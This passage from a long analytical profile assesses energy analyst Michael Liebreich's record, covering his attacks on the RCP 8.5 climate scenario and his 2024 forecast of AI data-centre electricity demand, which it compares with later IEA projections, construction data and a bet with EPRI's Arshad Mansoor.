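He also accused climate scientists of relying on an implausible scenario called RCP 8.5. In this scenario, published in 2011, greenhouse gases add 8.5 watts of heating per square metre by 2100 and the world warms by about 4.3°C. According to McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026) in *Factcheck*, the scenario's designers meant it to represent the high end of what might happen without climate policy, but some researchers presented it as "business as usual". Liebreich campaigned against it on Twitter with the hashtag #RCP85isBollox, which he has variously dated to 2018 and 2019.

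In *RCP 8.5 is officially bollox*, Liebreich objects to the amount of coal the scenario assumes. He calculates that coal use would have to grow about sevenfold between 2015 and 2100, but it grew by less than 10% in the first ten years. Hausfather and colleagues put the increase at fivefold. In a 2017 paper, Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi had already questioned whether the world has that much recoverable coal. The modellers included so much because they assumed that oil would run out and that people would turn coal into liquid fuel for transport, even as electric cars were spreading.

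In December 2019 Liebreich predicted that within ten years it would become clear that the high-emissions scenario RCP 8.5 was no longer plausible. In April 2026, more than three years before his deadline, the researchers who design scenarios for the next round of climate modelling called emissions that high "implausible".

They attributed the change to cheaper renewables, climate policy and recent emissions. Liebreich called this a fig leaf and said the scenario had been implausible from the start. Hausfather and colleagues agree that it was never likely, but estimate that the average scenario without climate policy led to about 3.5°C of warming by 2100, compared with 2.8°C under current policies. On that estimate, the world has made real progress, though much less than a comparison with RCP 8.5 suggests.

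Liebreich went further, writing that by 2017 nobody had any justification for using RCP 8.5 for any purpose. The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2026), in *Scenarios, schmenarios*, gives good reasons to disagree. Researchers who wanted to study a world 3°C or 4°C warmer needed enough model runs that reached those temperatures, and in practice only the highest scenario provided them. In one set of ice sheet models, even RCP 8.5 produced less melting in Greenland than scientists had observed. Liebreich objects that you cannot learn when a kettle will boil on a low setting by timing it on a high one. His objection is fair for the timing of slow changes such as melting ice, but it matters much less for a study of what a 3°C world would be like.

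### Mistakes and changes of mind

In 2025, Liebreich wrote incorrectly that the IPCC was about to endorse an older scenario, SSP3-7.0, as its new worst case in place of RCP 8.5. McSweeney and colleagues explain that the IPCC neither designs nor owns the scenarios. The scientists who do design them produced a new set, whose highest scenario leads to about 3.3°C of warming by 2100, with a range of 2.5°C to 4.4°C. Liebreich had given 3.5°C as the plausible worst case, which leaves out the upper part of that range.

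He has been more open about changing his mind on gas. For years he rejected gas as a "transition fuel" because he thought a country that built gas plants would be stuck with them. In 2025 he wrote "I was wrong". He now thinks flexible gas plants can replace coal and then run for fewer hours each year as wind, solar and batteries grow, if their owners are paid enough to keep them available. This view suits Equinor, the oil and gas company he advises, but he supported it with published cost estimates that others can check.

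His views on hydrogen changed in the other direction. In 2024 he told readers who wanted "a smile" to look at what he had written about it in 2018, before the research that led to the ladder. In a BNEF column from November 2011, he called for an end to the annual UN climate conferences, arguing that they were getting in the way of clean energy. After the 2015 conference produced the Paris Agreement, he wrote that he was "very glad no one listened to me".

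## How he came to forecast AI's electricity demand

Liebreich came to the subject through a client. In November 2021, a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, he launched a white paper, *Green Giants*, at the UN climate conference in Glasgow. Liebreich Associates produced it for Start Campus, which was about to build a data centre at Sines on the Portuguese coast, according to Global Parques' *Europe's digital future will be built around "Green Giant" data centres*. Two investment firms, Davidson Kempner and Pioneer Point Partners, owned Start Campus, according to The Tech Capital's *Portugal lands first mega hyperscale campus with $4.2bn investment*.

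Most of Europe's large data centres were in or near Frankfurt, London, Amsterdam, Paris and Dublin, where land, power and cooling water were running short. The paper proposed sites of well over 100MW outside those cities, in places with cheap renewable power, ideally of two or more kinds so that supply could match demand hour by hour. These sites would reuse old industrial infrastructure, sell their waste heat and help stabilise the grid. The paper estimated that their overall costs would be up to 25% lower than at the best city sites.

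Its main example was the client's project, a 495MW campus beside a closed coal power station, with about 1GW of dedicated renewable power. Even if those renewables averaged 42% of full output, as the Thornton Bank wind farm did, they would supply only 420MW on average, so a campus running near full capacity would still need power from the grid.

In Cleaning Up's *Inside Europe's Largest AI Data Centre* (2025), Liebreich said the investors wanted the paper to raise the profile of the idea when hardly anyone took it seriously. The plan for Sines has since grown to 1.2GW, and Microsoft has announced a $10 billion investment there.

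### The 2024 essay

At the end of 2024, Liebreich wrote an essay for BNEF, *Generative AI: The Power and the Glory*, which considered whether AI's demand for electricity was a lasting change or another false alarm. He concluded that the demand was real but smaller than most forecasters expected.

He began with earlier forecasts that had proved too high. In 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in Forbes that the internet could be using half of America's electricity within a decade, but in 2011 data centres used less than 2%. In 2015 two Huawei researchers forecast that data centres might use 1,700TWh a year worldwide by 2022, more than three times what they used in 2025.

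Those forecasts failed largely because companies moved their computing from their own server rooms to large shared sites, which ran better machines and wasted less power on cooling. In 2007 the average data centre drew 2.7 units of electricity for every unit that reached its servers. By 2021 it drew 1.5, a saving of 44%. Operators cannot repeat most of that saving, since going from 1.5 to 1.1, the best level Liebreich mentions, would save only another 27%. He acknowledged that the move to shared sites was slowing by 2020. The failed forecasts are a good reason to distrust simple extrapolation, but we can't infer much from them about how much electricity AI will need.

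Liebreich also doubted that customers would pay for AI as quickly as companies were spending on it. He relied on David Cahn of the venture capital firm Sequoia, who calculated in June 2024 that technology companies needed $600 billion a year in AI revenue to justify their spending and could expect $100 billion at most in the near term. The $600 billion works out to $600 a year for each of a billion well-connected people, about as much as a mobile phone bill. Liebreich thought people might eventually pay that much, but that it could take a decade.

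Customers seem to be paying sooner than Liebreich expected, but the spending that their money has to justify has also grown. According to the IEA in 2026, the major providers of AI models reported three times as many active users and five times as much revenue as a year earlier. If revenue only doubled each year from Cahn's $100 billion, it would reach $600 billion in about 2.6 years, well short of a decade. Five technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA expects them to spend 75% more in 2026, or about $700 billion.

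More efficient chips were another reason for caution. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, said that training one very large model took 4MW with its new chips and 15MW with the previous generation, although each new chip drew 70% more power. But people use more computing when it gets cheaper, which economists call the Jevons effect. Liebreich wrote that the effect usually cancels a quarter to a third of an efficiency gain but could be far stronger for AI.

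So far, AI use has grown faster than AI's energy efficiency. The IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, yet AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025. Those figures imply that the data centres did at least fifteen times as much work as the year before. Some newer uses, such as video generation and agents that carry out long tasks, take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple question.

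His best argument was that construction is slow. Dominion Energy, which supplies northern Virginia, paused new data centre connections for several months in 2022, and Ireland's grid operator has stopped new ones in Dublin until 2028. Transformers and electricians were also scarce. When Liebreich visited Sines in October 2025, nearly four years after work began, Start Campus was still expanding its first building there to 29MW, about 2.5% of the planned total. Its chief executive, Robert Dunn, hoped to finish the rest by 2030, and expected the buildings to cost about €10 billion and the customers' equipment another €40 billion.

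Some companies build much faster. Dunn told him that Elon Musk had built a gigawatt-scale site in less than a year, though Dunn thought building so fast would leave mistakes that are hard to fix once the machines are running. The IEA found through satellite tracking that the capacity of the most advanced AI sites more than tripled in 18 months. But the agency agrees with Liebreich about the bottlenecks, and expects a shortage of memory for AI chips to continue until at least the end of 2027.

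### The forecast for 2030

Liebreich expected the United States to add about 30GW of data centre capacity by 2030 and the rest of the world no more than 15GW. He did not show how he arrived at either number. He said his estimate was somewhat higher than those of the IEA and America's Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, and well below that of the chip analysis firm SemiAnalysis. SemiAnalysis expected the United States alone to need 76GW of new supply.

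His forecast was in line with those of the cautious forecasters. The commission expected 21GW to 35GW in the United States. The IEA expected data centres worldwide to use an additional 120TWh to 390TWh, and his 45GW, running all year, would use about 394TWh (45 × 8.76).

The IEA has since raised its projections. Its 2025 figures, which SEforALL's *Three Numbers That Define AI's Energy Decade* repeats, were 415TWh for 2024 and about 945TWh for 2030. In 2026 it projected 950TWh, and by November roughly 1,000TWh, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy consumption could double by 2030 straining grids, IEA warns* (2026). The table shows each projection's increase over the 415TWh of 2024 as a constant load.

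| Projection | Use in 2030 | Increase since 2024 | Equivalent constant load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liebreich, 2024, at full load | 809TWh | 394TWh | 45GW |
| IEA, 2025 | 945TWh | 530TWh | 61GW |
| IEA, earlier in 2026 | 950TWh | 535TWh | 61GW |
| IEA, November 2026 | about 1,000TWh | 585TWh | 67GW |

This comparison is the most generous to Liebreich, because data centres do not run at full load all year. BNEF counted 84GW of capacity and 500TWh of use in 2025, or 68% of full load, according to City AM's *Data centres to consume tenth of global power by 2050*. At that rate, his 45GW would use 268TWh a year, about half the increase the IEA expects. He called the 45GW "demand" in one place and wrote of "capacity" in another, so he could have meant either.

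Even on the generous reading, growth in data centres' electricity use would have to slow for his forecast to be right. Data centres used about 70TWh more in 2025 than in 2024, and six years at that pace would add about 420TWh.

The construction figures support the same conclusion. Global operating capacity rose from just over 25GW in 2020 to more than 57GW, according to Knight Frank's *Taking Stock of Sustainability* (2025). The property consultancy's total is far lower than BNEF's, which shows how uncertain the totals are, but by its count the industry still added about 6.4GW a year before most of the AI money arrived. Liebreich was right that construction would hold the industry back, but his forecast, which requires 7.5GW a year, allowed for very little acceleration.

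### What would supply the power

Liebreich expected technology companies to end up buying power much as other large users do, through the grid and mostly from wind, solar and batteries, with a little gas. A company that built its own power station beside a data centre would have two difficult projects to manage instead of one. If it stayed off the grid, it would also have to balance supply and demand itself.

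Liebreich thought new nuclear plants would arrive too late and cost too much. Power from new large reactors in the United States and Europe cost about $180 per megawatt-hour, and the reactors were opening five to 15 years late. He saw no reason why the first small modular reactors, which companies hope to make largely in factories, would be cheaper, and he doubted that later ones would get below $120 without subsidies. NuScale, once the American developer closest to building one, had promised $58, raised that to $89 and cancelled its first projects. Liebreich put the figure without subsidies at $140. He thought it made more sense to reopen a closed reactor. An investment bank estimated that Microsoft would pay $110 to $115 for power from one at Three Mile Island.

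His timing for nuclear power looks sound, but gas has become more important than he hoped. The IEA expects data centres to have 15GW to 27GW of gas generation on their own sites by 2030, mostly in the United States, because grid connections take so long. It also found that these sites need 30% to 70% more generating capacity than their demand, to cover breakdowns and swings in load. This supports Liebreich's warning about the cost of data centres supplying their own power, though companies in a hurry are willing to pay it.

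He had a personal interest in some of what he recommended. In the essay, he describes closed-loop geothermal power as "highly attractive", and he chairs the advisory board of Eavor, which develops it. He also presents Sines as a model and cites the 2021 white paper without mentioning that Start Campus was the client. BNEF's note on the author mentions neither connection. He disclosed more on the podcast, where he told listeners that he was visiting Sines as Start Campus's guest, that he had worked on the project and that Davidson Kempner belonged to the podcast's Leadership Circle.

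These interests do not explain his low forecast. Other members of the Leadership Circle would also gain from a bigger boom. KKR had agreed with another investor to put up to $50 billion into AI data centres, and Copenhagen Infrastructure Partners began building one in Denmark in August 2026, according to the Cleaning Up newsletter.

### Shah's estimate and the bet with Mansoor

In April 2026 Jigar Shah, who ran a federal energy loan office under President Biden, published an estimate that Liebreich has used to support his own. According to Liebreich, Shah found that the United States added only 2.5GW of AI computing in 2025. Shah then assumed additions of 3GW in 2026, 5GW in 2027 and 7GW in 2028, with growth continuing after that, and reached 34GW by 2030.

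Shah's figure matches Liebreich's 30GW only loosely, because Liebreich was forecasting all data centres from the end of 2024, while Shah's figure covers AI computing and seems to start in 2026. Adding 2025 brings Shah's figure to 36.5GW. If Shah is right, Liebreich's American forecast is a little low and much of his error is elsewhere. Subtracting 36.5GW from the 61GW in the table leaves about 25GW for other countries and ordinary American data centres, and Liebreich allowed other countries at most 15GW.

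Liebreich defended his forecast in August 2026 against Arshad Mansoor, head of the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for more than 500 power companies. In Cleaning Up's *AI Has An Electricity Problem*, Mansoor predicted that the United States would add 100GW of AI computing by 2032, which is two and a half times Britain's average electricity demand. Liebreich thought "probably 50" was more realistic.

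Liebreich listed shortages of grid connections, transformers, generators, AI chips, memory, plumbers and electricians. He pointed out that if Shah was right about 2030, builders would have to add 66GW in the following two years, over 30GW a year, after adding about 10GW in 2030. Mansoor accepted that labour and equipment were short, but said that the boom had only just begun and that American regulators and markets were changing faster than he had seen in 30 years. He preferred to judge growth by manufacturers' order books, and gas turbine makers were adding production lines. Later in the conversation he called anything from 60GW to 100GW realistic.

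Liebreich's figure implies a slump, because going from 34GW in 2030 to 50GW in 2032 means adding 8GW a year, less than is added in 2030 on Shah's path. This fits his view of the finances. He said that the large technology companies were staking roughly their whole balance sheets on data centres full of chips that last five years, and put the chance of avoiding a correction before 2032 "as close to zero as I can imagine". Mansoor also expected a stock market correction, but thought that construction would continue. The IEA says that companies can no longer fund data centres from their own balance sheets, which leaves construction vulnerable if lenders become less willing to lend.

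Liebreich and Mansoor bet a meal at a good Indian restaurant. If the United States has not added 100GW by 2032, Mansoor will buy Liebreich dinner in London; otherwise Liebreich will fly over and pay. They did not agree whose count to use or what qualifies as AI computing. The bet is also a poor test of Liebreich's forecast, because he would win at 95GW, almost double what he predicted.

They agreed that planners should not treat the connection queue, the list of projects asking to join a grid, as a forecast. Texas has a 77GW grid and requests for 410GW, of which Liebreich expected 10GW to 40GW to go ahead. In Britain, IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030* reports that 140 proposed schemes could need 50GW, but Mansoor expected about 5GW.

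Mansoor wanted developers to put down about $5 million for a 500MW connection, an approach he said had helped clear American queues. Liebreich thought this was too little to deter anyone planning a $30 billion site, particularly if a place in the queue helped sell shares. He remembered solar companies signing contracts for silicon at $400 or more a kilogram to satisfy stock market analysts, before the price fell back to $20.

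They also argued about flexibility. Mansoor compared the grid to a hotel that is half empty except at holidays, and said that data centres could connect sooner if they agreed to use less power at the busiest times. Liebreich was happy for them to use batteries or backup generators, but could not see why the owner of a $60 billion site would slow down its computers. Mansoor answered that an owner might gladly do so a few times a year to open in three years instead of five. Mansoor is right. In his British example, six hours of flexibility a year, less than 0.1% of the time, might allow the grid to connect 6GW instead of 2GW.

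They had similar views on nuclear power. More than half of EPRI's engineers work on it, yet Mansoor expected new reactor designs to supply only 0.5GW to 1GW by 2032. He agreed to come back in 2028 to see whether companies had begun building ten advanced reactors in the United States, ten in China and ten elsewhere.

### Jobs, local opposition and guardrails

Liebreich doubts the forecasts but not the technology. He used AI tools about 500 times while writing the 2024 essay, and had begun to pay for them. Around Christmas 2025, he built a website for collecting quotations in about six weeks, working a couple of hours a day, without writing any code. He told his co-host Bryony Worthington that "the thing is real" in the Cleaning Up episode they recorded in San Francisco in April 2026.

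In 2024 Liebreich wrote that if AI brought forward the electrification of heating, transport and industry by one year, this would more than offset the climate impact of its power use. By April 2026 he had seen few of the benefits he expected AI to bring to energy, such as faster planning, better substation designs or new battery materials, and he compared the situation to a phoney war.

Liebreich asked Worthington who would have the money to pay for AI if it replaced junior lawyers, doctors, coders and bookkeepers. He did not offer an answer, and said they should return to the subject of universal basic income when there was more evidence. In August he told Mansoor that young people could not save junior posts by keeping the technology "in the box". He also worried that data centres would threaten jobs by hiring so many electricians and buying so much equipment that other local businesses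 could not afford them.

Mansoor considered public opposition the industry's biggest obstacle and thought that fear of AI itself was driving much of it. He compared the opponents to people who once feared that trains would damage their brains. Liebreich objected that air pollution, water quality and electricity prices were real concerns, and that people in Virginia would not accept higher bills because AI was improving medical care in Bangladesh. He proposed connecting data centres quickly and making their owners pay the full cost. He criticised the British government for instead offering data centres cheap power in Scotland, because other customers would have to cover the discount.

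He also complained that the people who profit from AI are very well connected politically and that "all guardrails seem to have been ignored". When Mansoor disagreed, Liebreich returned to electricity prices without saying which guardrails he meant. In the essay and both 2026 episodes, he takes no position on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The closest he comes is a joke at the end of the essay, telling readers worried about being replaced by machines to relax because the human brain runs on only about 20 watts.
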